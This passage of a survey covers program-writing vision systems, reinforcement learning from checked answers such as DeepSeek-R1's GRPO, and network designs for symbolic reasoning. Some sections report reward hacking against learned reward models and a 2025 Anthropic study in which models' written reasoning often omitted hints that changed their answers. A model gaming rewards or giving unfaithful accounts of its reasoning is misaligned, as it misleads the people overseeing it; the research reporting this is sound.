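*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) describes VisProg, a system built around the text-only language model GPT-3. The prompt contains some instructions paired with hand-written programs, followed by a new instruction. GPT-3 writes a program for the new instruction without any change to its weights. Each line of the program calls one of 20 modules. Some modules run ready-made vision networks, such as an object detector or ViLT, which answers questions about a picture. Others are ordinary code for cropping an image or counting boxes.

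One of the questions is whether a small truck is to the left or the right of the people wearing helmets. The program finds these people, crops the image to the area on their left, and uses ViLT to check whether the crop contains a small truck.

Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had the language model write ordinary Python instead. Their prompt lists the available functions, with the inputs, output and purpose of each and some examples of their use, but leaves out the code inside them. A program in this style for "How many cubes are left of the red sphere?" could be:

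```
cubes = image.find("cube")
sphere = image.find("red sphere")[0]
left = [c for c in cubes
        if c.horizontal_center < sphere.horizontal_center]
return len(left)
```

Here *find* runs a pretrained object detector, while Python compares and counts exactly, whatever the objects are. The variable *sphere* binds the object to its role. But CLEVR's separate steps for "red" and "sphere" are now a single phrase, so the detector alone must handle unfamiliar pairings of color and shape.

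The table compares each system with one of its own vision models used alone and with the best system in the same study that was trained on the task. GQA contains multi-step questions about photographs, and RefCOCO tasks involve finding the object that a phrase describes. OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge, and NExT-QA questions are about videos.

| Test | System | Vision model alone | With programs | Trained on the task |
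|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (a sample) | VisProg | 47.8% | 50.5% | – |
| NLVR2 | VisProg | – | 62.4% | 76.3% |
| GQA | ViperGPT | 44.7% | 48.1% | 72.1% |
| RefCOCO | ViperGPT | 55.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| OK-VQA | ViperGPT | 45.9% | 51.9% | 58.8% |
| NExT-QA | ViperGPT | – | 60.0% | 63.1% |

Programs improved on the vision models they called, but systems trained on the task usually did much better. The exception was the hard part of NExT-QA, where ViperGPT scored 56.4% on questions about causes and the best trained system scored 47.8%. VisProg's small gain on GQA came from a majority vote over five runs with different examples in the prompt. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored only 48.2%. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 GQA questions and found that wrong programs were the most common source of error, affecting 16% of the questions.

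### The help that is still in the prompt

VisProg needs some annotated programs, but far fewer than earlier systems. Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 GQA questions and 16 NLVR2 statements. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* used 270 programs for CLEVR, but it had to train a network on them from scratch. GPT-3 needs only a few examples because it was already trained on a great deal of text and code. People also wrote VisProg's list of functions, and its vision models had their own training data.

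ViperGPT's prompt includes examples written for each dataset, and according to *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024), its performance depends heavily on them. The paper proposes generating the examples automatically and having the model correct its own programs. But *pySpatial* (2026), a system for questions about three-dimensional scenes, still uses a hand-written prompt with a documented set of functions and sample questions with their code.

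A fixed list of functions also has the same weakness as CLEVR's fixed DSL, since its designers have to foresee every operation. VADAR (Marsili and colleagues, 2025) has a language model invent new functions after reading the questions but before solving any. This order worked poorly, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Transductive Visual Programming* that 94.2% of VADAR's programs still relied on the basic functions.

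The TVP system solves questions before it writes new functions. It starts with five basic functions and saves the programs that a vision-language model judges to be good. It then groups similar questions and writes a new function for the steps that their programs share, such as calculating the ratio of two objects' sizes. TVP adds the function to its library only if every program in the group still runs after being rewritten to use it and the vision-language model accepts enough of the results.

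Wu and colleagues tested TVP on Omni3D-Bench, which has 501 questions about sizes and distances in photographs. TVP scored 33.3%, VADAR 29.9%, and GPT-4o answering directly 27.2%. GPT-4o also wrote TVP's programs, so the gain over direct answers came from how TVP used the model. Most of this gain didn't depend on the new functions, since TVP still scored 31.7% with only the five basic ones and its saved solutions as examples. TVP also went through the test questions three times, without their answers, which gave it practice the other systems didn't have.

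Programs helped most with measurement. TVP came within 10% of the right number on 19.3% of numerical questions, compared with 8.2% for GPT-4o. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o answered directly and did better than TVP (65.3% against 60.0%).

### Learning from what happens when a program runs

Running a program gives some feedback without any annotation, because a program that crashes is wrong. If the task is to write code that reproduces a picture, the output also shows how close the program came. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) describes a reward that is zero when the code produces no valid picture and otherwise measures the picture's similarity to the target. *IR4RL* (2026) points out that imitating a reference program can penalize different code that draws the same picture, a problem this kind of reward avoids. In *CodingDINO* (2026), the model can inspect its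 picture and revise the program before getting a reward, although it first trains on verified examples from a teacher. A wrong program is unlikely to reproduce a detailed picture by chance, so spurious programs should be rarer here than with yes-or-no questions.

Questions about photographs are harder to check, since a program may run perfectly and answer a different question. Marsili and Gkixoari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, replaced the missing answers with a judge. Their system, VALOR, trains a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write a plan and then a Python program. The reward combines six checks, each of which gives 0 or 1:

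R = format × (λ₁ · syntax + λ₂ · logic + λ₃ · attributes + λ₄ · spatial relations + λ₅ · adherence)

The Python interpreter checks the format and syntax. A much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the plan makes sense, includes the right attributes and spatial relations, and matches the code. Training used 800 questions without answers, half of them from Omni3D-Bench. On 100 other questions from that benchmark, the score rose from 37.5% to 43.9%.

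This method needs no human labels but depends on a good judge model. Gemini's ratings matched human ratings 87% of the time, while those of two open models matched only 15% and 7% of the time. Gemini now provides much of the supervision that people used to provide, and it was trained on data that people produced.

Another approach trains the vision models but not the program writer. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), a language model writes VisProg programs, and training propagates errors in the answers back through these programs to the vision models. Training begins with programs that call a vision model once and works up to four calls, much like the curriculum of the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner.

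Some systems have no fixed set of vision functions at all. *PyVision* (2025) has the model write whatever Python tools a question seems to need. Later researchers trained models to do this with reinforcement learning, but the models tended to stop using tools as training went on. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, therefore added a bonus for each tool call, which the model gets only if its answer is right:

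R = a + 0.1 · n · a

Here *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n* is the number of calls. A right answer after three calls earns 1.3. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, the trained model scored 44.0%. The same base model scored 36.7% without this training and 37.1% after reinforcement learning with reasoning in text only. But before the reinforcement learning, the model had imitated 44,000 synthetic examples of tool use, so it didn't learn to use tools from answers alone. The bonus also rewards useless calls as long as the answer is right.

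### Are programs better than direct answers?

Comparisons between different models can't settle this question, because a stronger model may do better with or without programs. *SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of having the same model, Gemma 4 31B, answer questions from 20 spatial reasoning benchmarks.

| How the model answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Directly, without tools | 53.4% |
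| With one complete program | 55.2% |
| By calling tools from a menu | 56.7% |
| With Python written one step at a time | 59.9% |

A complete program, as in ViperGPT, added less than two points. The model gained much more when it received each result before writing the next step, because it could then detect a bad outline of an object or an impossible distance. Programs can also make a good model worse. With the same Gemma model, VADAR scored 33.3% to 44.6% on the four benchmarks it could handle, while the model alone scored 51.7% to 58.3%.

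Cho and colleagues also tested the system with parts of the function library removed, using a smaller model and fewer questions. The full system scored 56.9%. Without the hand-written functions for geometry and similar tasks, it scored 56.4%, because the model could write these calculations itself. Without the pretrained vision tools, it scored 51.4%, compared with 48.7% for the model answering directly. The system can therefore now do almost as well without the hand-written functions, but it still depends on the separately trained vision models.

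Models that answer directly have meanwhile improved quickly. *S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a general coding agent a set of vision tools and compared it with the latest models on two tests of spatial reasoning.

| System | MMSI-Bench | ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| GPT-6, direct | 71.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct | 50.4% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, agent without vision tools | 52.6% | 61.8% |
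| Qwen3.8-27B, agent with vision tools | 66.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, direct | 60.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, agent without vision tools | 62.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, agent with vision tools | 74.1% | 90.5% |

When answering directly, GPT-6 scored about 30 points higher than GPT-5.4 on both tests, a larger gain than the tools gave either of the other models. The tools added 20.5 points to Qwen's score on ReVSI but only 9.6 to that of Gemini, the stronger model. With SpatialClaw, the gains were 13.2 points for Qwen and 2.7 for Gemini. The best result on both tests still came from a model with tools. GPT-6 was not tested with tools here, so the comparison doesn't show how much they would help it.

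Direct answers can also be more accurate than programs on simple tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88.6% on a counting test by answering directly, while VALOR's programs scored 75.9% because its object detector made more mistakes. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) reports the opposite for questions about sets of objects, where the strongest direct model reached only 42.1% even when given the same outside facts as the program-based system. Programs seem most useful when a question needs exact calculation with things the vision tools recognize reliably.

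### Learning steps from checked answers

A language model can also write its steps as ordinary text, as in the 2021 scratchpad work, where people supplied example steps for training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the company DeepSeek, describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero that learned to write long solutions without such examples. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained language model, and was trained on mathematics, programming and logic questions whose answers software could check.

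The reward has two parts with equal weight. One is for a correct answer. For a mathematics problem, a rule compares the final number with the right one, and for a programming problem, software runs the code on test cases. The other is for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. Nothing in the reward depends on what the reasoning contains. Each training step works as follows:

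1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 32 questions.
2. The checker gives each solution a reward *r*.
3. The system compares each reward with the others for the same question and calculates the solution's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Limits on the size of each change keep the model close to its earlier versions.

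This method, called GRPO, resembles REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline. Suppose all 16 solutions have the right format and four have the right answer. The accuracy rewards then have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one solution is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

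Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions to roughly 208,000 different questions. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%. Some early summaries, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0%, the figure in the paper's first version.

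The solutions also became much longer during training. The model increasingly checked its work, tried other approaches, and wrote "wait" before going back over an earlier step. The reinforcement learning included no examples of this behavior, though the pretraining data may well have. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning before the reinforcement learning, so it isn't a case of answer-only training.

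### The checker is also a program

The rule that compares two numbers and the compiler that runs the test cases are both hand-written symbolic programs, so *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) calls the rewards symbolic. People no longer have to write the steps, but they still have to supply a way to recognize a right answer, and usually the answer itself. This is often much easier than writing the steps, as with AlphaNPI's test of whether a list is sorted.

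Automatic checkers exist for mathematics problems with a definite answer, code with good tests, many logic puzzles, and proofs in a formal language such as Lean, but not for most writing, advice or open-ended questions. For these, DeepSeek used reward models, networks trained to predict which response is better or whether a response is safe. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. Training with them for longer led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without giving better responses.

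### Should feedback cover each step or only the answer?

An answer check gives one number for a whole solution, which for R1-Zero could be tens of thousands of words or symbols long. When a solution fails, training makes its correct steps less likely along with the mistake that ruined it. Feedback on each step would avoid this, but a person or an automated system would have to judge the steps.

Two studies of mathematics problems shaped the early debate. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that feedback on answers produced about as many right answers as feedback on steps and needed fewer labels, but more of those right answers rested on faulty reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps and trained a network on them to pick the best of many solutions. It picked a correct solution for 78% of a set of competition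 problems, compared with 72% for a network trained on final answers. However, their networks only chose between finished solutions, which tests a scoring network less severely than training a model to maximize its scores.

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to score steps or answers in reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. R1-Zero's success showed that feedback on answers alone can be enough when the model already solves some of the problems and the checker is reliable.

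VALOR shows that feedback on the steps is still useful when there are no answers to check. Its judge scores separate aspects of the plan instead. Training the same model to imitate high-scoring programs worked less well than reinforcement learning (38.3% against 44.0% on Omni3D-Bench), perhaps because imitation doesn't use the low-scoring ones. With formal proofs, feedback can be both reliable and detailed, because a proof checker verifies every step by fixed rules. But a person or a program must first translate the problem into the formal language.

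### New procedures or familiar ones?

DeepSeek described R1-Zero's reasoning as emerging from reinforcement learning, but the pretrained model may already have been able to produce good solutions and rarely done so until training made them more common. GRPO can only reward solutions that the model writes. Zhao and colleagues report the same limit in their tool-using models, which get no training signal from questions where every attempt fails.

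Researchers test the second explanation by giving the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 256, the chance of at least one success is 99.4%. A model that nearly always fails on one attempt may therefore succeed when given many. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models trained on checked answers did better with one attempt, but that their original versions solved more problems when both had many attempts. Training seemed to favor some solutions and lose others. The same year, however, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found that after much longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved problems that the original version had failed in every attempt.

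These results are compatible if the outcome depends on how long the training lasts and what it includes. The distinction between old and new abilities is also less sharp than it sounds. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each right 70% of the time, it completes the whole solution in only 2.8% of attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 60% of attempts, even though no step is new. For a solution of 50 steps, the same change raises the success rate from practically zero to 7.7%, which would look like a new ability in almost any test.

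### Do the written steps produce the answer?

ViperGPT returns its program's output as the answer, so the steps in the program do determine it. Surís and colleagues contrast this with jointly trained module networks, whose modules often don't perform their intended functions. But reading the program still wouldn't reveal whether a detector it calls finds "red spheres" by some irrelevant feature.

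When a model reads the results of its programs and writes the answer itself, the answer is no longer guaranteed to follow from those results. Gong and colleagues examined failures of SpatialClaw in which the tools had returned the right measurements. Sometimes the model misread the measurements, for example by reversing the direction of a rotation. In other cases it ignored them and judged from the pictures, or rejected a correct result for an unrelated reason.

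Steps written as text offer even less assurance. R1-Zero's reward depended only on whether the answer was right and the format correct, so wrong, irrelevant or unreadable steps would not lower it. The model sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this more directly in 2025 by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, an accurate account of the reasoning should have mentioned it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Written steps can still help a model compute the answer by serving as its memory, as in a scratchpad, and R1-Zero's long solutions came with far better results. But the text can leave out what decided the answer,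 so it is weak evidence that the model followed the procedure it describes.

### New combinations and longer inputs

Tests like SCAN depend on knowing what was in the training data. When a model has trained on much of the internet, it is hard to guarantee that a particular combination was absent. Marsili and Gkioxari raise this problem for their own comparisons, since little is known about what many vision-language models trained on. A high score on an old test may therefore reflect memorization, so researchers increasingly use puzzles of adjustable size or previously unsolved problems.

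In 2025, Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the researchers added disks, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. Critics replied that the largest versions required more moves than the models could write out, and that the models could instead write a short program to generate the moves. These results predate current models, but small error rates still add up over many moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the 4,095 moves of the 12-disk puzzle in only 1.7% of attempts, while an interpreter running a correct program would make no mistakes.

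Recent results in mathematics are much more favorable. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* describes how a general-purpose language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. The model can't have memorized the counterexample, because nobody had found one before. The essay also compares two systems for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system reached silver-medal level by searching for proofs in Lean, after people had translated the problems by hand. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold-medal level.

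The essay concludes that symbol systems work best as external tools for a flexible network, much as people use written equations. The comparison only partly supports this, because the language models also improved between 2024 and 2025. Solving a hard problem once is also different from applying a rule correctly to every input. Mathematicians solve hard problems but still make mistakes in long calculations, so they, like the coding agents above, use programs for these.

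## Can the design of the network take the place of supervision?

Pretrained language models can do without annotated programs partly because their training data already contains many programs and solutions written by people. Some researchers instead train a network from scratch on inputs and answers, but build in a part that suits symbol-like operations in general, such as a memory, a channel that carries only comparisons, or a step that the network can repeat. The designer still decides which kinds of computation are easy for the network, but doesn't write a program for any task.

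### A memory that gradient descent can train

An ordinary program stores a value at an address and looks it up later. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, gave a network a memory that works in a similar way. A controller network reads from and writes to a table M with 128 rows of numbers. Much as Neural Programmer mixes operations instead of choosing one, the controller gives every row *i* a weight w(i), and the weights add up to 1. Reading returns a weighted average of the rows:

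r = Σ w(i) M(i), summed over all rows i

Writing erases part of each row and then adds something new, in proportion to the same kind of weight:

new M(i) = M(i) · (1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a

Here *e* specifies what to erase and *a* what to add. If row 5 has a weight of 1 and every entry of *e* is 1, *a* replaces row 5 and the other rows don't change.

The controller can address rows by content, which gives high weights to rows that resemble a vector it produces. It can also address them by location, for example by moving its previous weights down one row. Location matters for variable binding because a procedure that multiplies *x* by *y* has to find both numbers, whatever their values. But repeated shifts blur the address. If a shift puts 0.8 of the weight on the intended row and 0.1 on each neighbor, a second such shift leaves only 0.66 on the right row. The network therefore sharpens the weights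 by raising them to a power and rescaling them. Squaring 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and rescaling the results raises the middle weight to 0.97.

The Neural Turing Machine was trained to copy sequences of up to 20 random eight-bit patterns. It then copied 50 patterns with very few mistakes. On a sequence of 120, it duplicated one pattern, which pushed everything after it one place back. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, failed soon after 20. The Neural Turing Machine's reads and writes followed a procedure that a programmer might have written: put each pattern in the next row of memory, go back to the first row, and read the rows in order. It learned this without being given a trace of the steps. It also learned to sort, and to name the item that follows a given one in a list. It was less successful at repeating a sequence a requested number of times. Beyond the ten repetitions used in training,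 it kept copying but no longer marked the end correctly.

The machine was hard to train, probably because one badly placed write can spoil many later reads, and training has to trace the error back through all those steps. Graves and colleagues capped the size of the gradients. According to *Lie Access Neural Turing Machine* (2016), other researchers soon needed several changes to improve convergence. Programmers who rebuilt the system reported slow learning or gradients that became invalid numbers, and the first stable open-source version came out only in 2018.

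### Keeping roles apart from values

The controller of a Neural Turing Machine receives the input itself, so any rule it learns can depend on what the training items look like. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, closed off this route in their Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). Each entry in its memory is a pair. The value is a list of features that an image network computes, and the key is a vector that the controller writes. When a new image with features *z* arrives, the system compares it with the stored features z(i) and retrieves the matching keys:

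retrieved key = Σ w(i) · key(i), with w = softmax(z · z(i))

Softmax turns the similarity scores into weights that add up to 1. The controller receives the retrieved key but never the image features. If the images are a cat, a dog and the same cat, the third one retrieves the key that the controller wrote for the first. A star, a moon and the same star lead to nearly the same sequence of keys, so a controller that has learned the ABA pattern from animals can recognize it in these images too.

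To decide whether two images are the same, the controller also needs a confidence value based on the raw similarity. This is because the memory has only one entry when the second image arrives, and that entry gets a weight of 1 whether it matches or not. Removing the confidence value impaired the network on this task but not on patterns like ABA, where finding the best match is enough.

Webb and colleagues used images of 100 written characters, withheld most of them from training, and tested each network only on the withheld ones. In the "matching pairs" task, the network sees a pair of characters that are either the same or different, and chooses another pair with the same relation. In the "missing member" task, it identifies which of the three characters in the first row is missing from the second.

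| Task | Characters in training | ESBN | ESBN without normalization | Transformer | Neural Turing Machine | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 2 | 100% | 50.1% | 72.3% | 53.3% | 50% |
| Matching pairs | 5 | 95.0% | 51.0% | 79.8% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Missing member | 5 | 99.7% | 62.0% | 32.1% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Patterns such as ABA | 5 | 99.2% | 95.2% | 67.1% | 64.9% | 25% |

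With two characters there are only four different training problems, yet the ESBN learned a rule that worked for the other 98 characters. In an earlier comparison, *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (Sinha, Webb and Cohen, 2020) attributed the ESBN's advantage over the Neural Turing Machine to the separate streams, since both systems look up memories by content.

As the fourth column of the table indicates, the system also gets help from normalization. Before comparing the images in a problem, it normalizes each feature across them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. If there are two identical images, this leaves only zeros, so their similarity score is 0. If the two images differ, each differing feature becomes positive for one and equally negative for the other, so the score is well below 0. (This calculation ignores any rescaling and shifting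 of the features that the system learns.) Much of the system's ability to tell same from different thus comes from the normalization. Normalization isn't sufficient, because the Transformer and the Neural Turing Machine in the table had it too. But without it the ESBN didn't learn the task at all at the settings tried, although Webb and colleagues note that longer training or other learning rates might have helped.

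### Attention that passes on relations

Transformers can have a similar separation. In ordinary attention, each object *i* compares itself with every object *j* and collects information from those that are relevant:

new xᵢ = Σ softmax(R)ᵢⱼ · v(xⱼ), with Rᵢⱼ = q(xᵢ) · k(xⱼ)

The learned maps *q* and *k* determine what to compare, and *v* determines what object *j* passes on. The comparison R is a relation between two objects, but the network uses it only to decide how much of *j*'s content to collect. The Abstractor, from Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, changes one term:

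new xᵢ = Σ softmax(R)ᵢⱼ · sⱼ

The symbol sⱼ identifies object *j*, in the simplest version by its position, and contains none of the object's features. For some tasks, the design leaves out the softmax. Suppose there is no softmax, s₁ is (1, 0), s₂ is (0, 1), and the comparison gives 1 for identical objects and 0 for different ones.

| Objects | R₁₁ and R₁₂ | What object 1 collects |
|---|---|---|
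| Cat, cat | 1 and 1 | (1, 1) |
| Letter A, letter A | 1 and 1 | (1, 1) |
| Cat, dog | 1 and 0 | (1, 0) |

The later layers can't tell two cats from two letters, so what they learn about one pair applies to the other.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the changed term by itself in a sorting task with lists of ten made-up objects. The Abstractor learned to sort from far fewer examples than either a standard Transformer or an otherwise identical network that used ordinary attention where the Abstractor passes on relations. Practice with a slightly different ordering sped up learning in the Abstractor but not in the Transformer.

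In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) present both designs as cases of one principle. A task is relational if the relations between all pairs of objects contain all the information in the objects that helps predict the correct answer. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that passes only these relations to the part of the network used for reasoning. They hypothesize that such a bottleneck makes networks learn abstract rules from few examples and apply them to new objects, because it leaves fewer wrong rules they could learn.

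*On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) supports the idea that a network's design can take the place of supervision. It describes CoRelNet, a very simple network that computes a table of similarities between objects and passes only that table to an ordinary small network. CoRelNet generalized to new objects at least as well as the ESBN, even when its image network had random, untrained weights. Adding the image features to the small network's input made generalization worse.

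Networks can also learn such relations without the bottleneck. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, found that simple networks without one learned equality from fairly little data. For a harder task, comparing pairs by whether their members were equal, the networks needed either a vast amount of data or earlier training on plain equality. In these cases the built-in constraint reduces the data needed, but more data or a suitable curriculum can replace it.

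### When the task needs the objects themselves

CoRelNet computes a single similarity score for each pair of objects, which isn't enough to distinguish a match in color from a match in shape. In one test, the network had to report whether two objects shared a color and whether they shared a shape, so there were four possible answers. With unfamiliar shapes, CoRelNet got 47.2% right and the Transformer got 89.1%. The Abstractor can compute several scores for each pair, and it did much better than CoRelNet on the card game SET, where players compare cards by color, number, pattern and shape.

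Irrelevant features also hurt performance. When each object had a distracting background color, an untrained image network no longer worked well, and even trained ones often needed a strong penalty to ignore the color. The bottleneck keeps object features out of the reasoning stage, but the model still has to learn which features to compare.

A symmetric score, which is the same for "A and B" as for "B and A", can't represent "greater than", so the Abstractor uses separate maps *q* and *k* for the two objects. But in the experiments with CoRelNet and the ESBN, separate maps hurt generalization to new objects. One possible reason is that *q* could return nearly the same vector for every object, so that the score would depend only on the other object and pass on one of its features. The Abstractor's success with "greater than" doesn't rule this out, because that test used new pairs of familiar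 objects.

Many tasks aren't strictly relational. To answer "What color is the cube left of the sphere?", a network can use relations to find the cube, but the cube's color is not a relation between objects. Networks for such tasks need a second path for content such as color. Altabaa and colleagues added a content path for algebra and calculus problems, and their network was more accurate than a standard Transformer of similar size. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, put both relational and sensory attention in every layer. Their network reached 89.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, while a slightly larger standard network reached 86.4%. It also learned relational games from less data, but this doesn't establish that it keeps the ESBN's ability to handle unfamiliar objects when content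 is no longer restricted.

In language, the benefit seems real but limited. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, trained small models on 10 million words. Models with some relational attention did better on grammar tests than matched Transformers, especially on sentence structure, but increasing the share further did not help.

### An exact operation can be hard to learn

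Arithmetic offers a more direct way to build in an operation. In 2018, Trask and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU), which is meant to learn which inputs to add, subtract, multiply or divide. It pushes each weight *w* toward −1, 0 or 1 and computes two results:

a = Σ wᵢxᵢ

m = exp( Σ wᵢ log(|xᵢ| + ε) )

The first operation, a, adds and subtracts. The second, m, multiplies and divides, because adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. The tiny constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A learned gate g mixes the two results into g·a + (1 − g)·m. With weights of 1, 1 and 0, the unit can add or multiply the first two of three numbers and ignore the third. These weights work for numbers of practically any size, whereas an ordinary network tends to fail outside the range it was trained on.

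Training often doesn't find the right weights, even when the network's design allows them. In 2020, Madsen and Johansen tested a task in which a network had to choose two groups of numbers from a list of 100, add up each group and multiply the sums. The neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) failed in all 100 runs, although it can represent products of positive numbers almost exactly. One cause is its ability to divide. If an input is 0.01 and its weight drifts to −1, the unit multiplies the result by 100, so a small change in a weight can cause a huge error. The NALU also multiplies by adding the logarithms of absolute values, which loses the signs, so −2 times 3 comes out as 6.

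Madsen and Johansen's own multiplication unit can't divide. It keeps each weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies these terms:

result = Π (wᵢxᵢ + 1 − wᵢ)

A weight of 1 includes xᵢ in the product, and a weight of 0 turns the term into 1, which leaves the product unchanged. At a weight of 0.5, an input of 0.01 gives a harmless 0.505. This unit succeeded in 98% of runs. It can represent fewer operations than the NALU, but those it can represent are easier to learn through small improvements.

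### Which programs do transformers learn?

The same gap between representing and learning appears when transformers have to handle longer inputs than those in training. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language, solves the task at every length. Each RASP-L instruction corresponds to something a transformer layer can easily do, such as changing every symbol separately or collecting information from earlier symbols. The language has no loops or branches, and a program can compare positions or move to the next one but can't do general arithmetic with them (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024, *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*).

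Copying illustrates the restrictions. If all the symbols are different, a short program can copy a sequence by finding the symbol it just wrote in the original and writing the one after it. This fails for the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, because the first 1 is followed by 0 and the second by 1. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, transformers generalized on copying distinct symbols, counting, sorting, and finding the most common symbol. They failed on copying with repeats, addition, and parity, for which nobody knew a RASP-L program. Labeling matching digits made such a program possible for addition and also helped the networks.

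These tests support the conjecture, but it remains imprecise. "Short" has no exact limit, and the lack of a known program doesn't prove that none exists. Huang and colleagues gave a more precise version in 2024. They proved that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on every task in a certain class, which they described with a related language, C-RASP. Membership in this class predicted fairly well whether real transformers would generalize to longer inputs on a task. But the idealized learner picks the simplest network that fits the training data, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do so.

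### Repeating the same step

RASP-L programs can't loop, but a looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so longer inputs can get more computation without new weights. Fan and colleagues studied tasks that can be solved by repeating one RASP-L program a number of times that depends on the input length *n*. For parity, each repetition can move the bits one place to the right and combine the bit that arrives at the answer position with the answer so far. The successive answers are running parities. Every bit counts in this task, so the network doesn't have to search for the relevant ones.

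Training uses the input *x*, the correct output *y* and the number of steps T, but no intermediate values. The network M runs T times before the system compares its output with *y*:

output = M(M(… M(x))), with T applications of M

Matching the number of steps to the problem's length helps because the same block is used for every length. On a problem of length 5, the first application of the block must produce something that four more applications can finish, and training on problems of length 4 teaches the block to finish in four. A block that carries out one useful step per application meets the requirements for all these lengths.

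Fan and colleagues trained the looped network on inputs of length below 20, starting with the shortest. It then computed parity almost perfectly for more than 40 bits. On copying and binary addition, it remained nearly perfect at ten symbols beyond the training length, where an ordinary transformer of comparable depth failed. A network that always looped 20 times did better than the ordinary one on some tasks but did not match the version with a variable number of steps. The full design also adds the original input again at every step, which usually helped.

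The step count is a modest form of supervision, since for most of these tasks it equals the length. But choosing it requires knowing that one step per symbol is enough, and the method doesn't cover tasks that need several loops one after another. At test time the network can instead stop at the step where its output has the highest confidence. This works nearly as well on tasks such as addition, where the answer doesn't change once the network has found it, but less well for single examples on tasks where further steps change the answer.

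*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examined how such networks handle problems longer than those they were trained on. Small looped transformers learned to follow chains of up to 12 relations in a graph of facts. On longer chains, one design continued the same pattern of attention from step to step. When the researchers replaced the internal state that a step takes as input, accuracy at the fourteenth step of a 20-step chain fell to 9.4%. This suggests that the network was building each step on the last one.

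### Small recursive models and puzzles

In 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), by Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, applied repeated computation to much harder puzzles. It has 27 million parameters, far fewer than large language models have, and alternates between a fast and a slow recurrent network. After training on 1,000 difficult Sudoku puzzles with their solutions but no solving steps, it solved 55.0% of new ones. It also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, where each task shows a few pairs of colored grids related by a rule, and the model must apply the same rule to a new grid.

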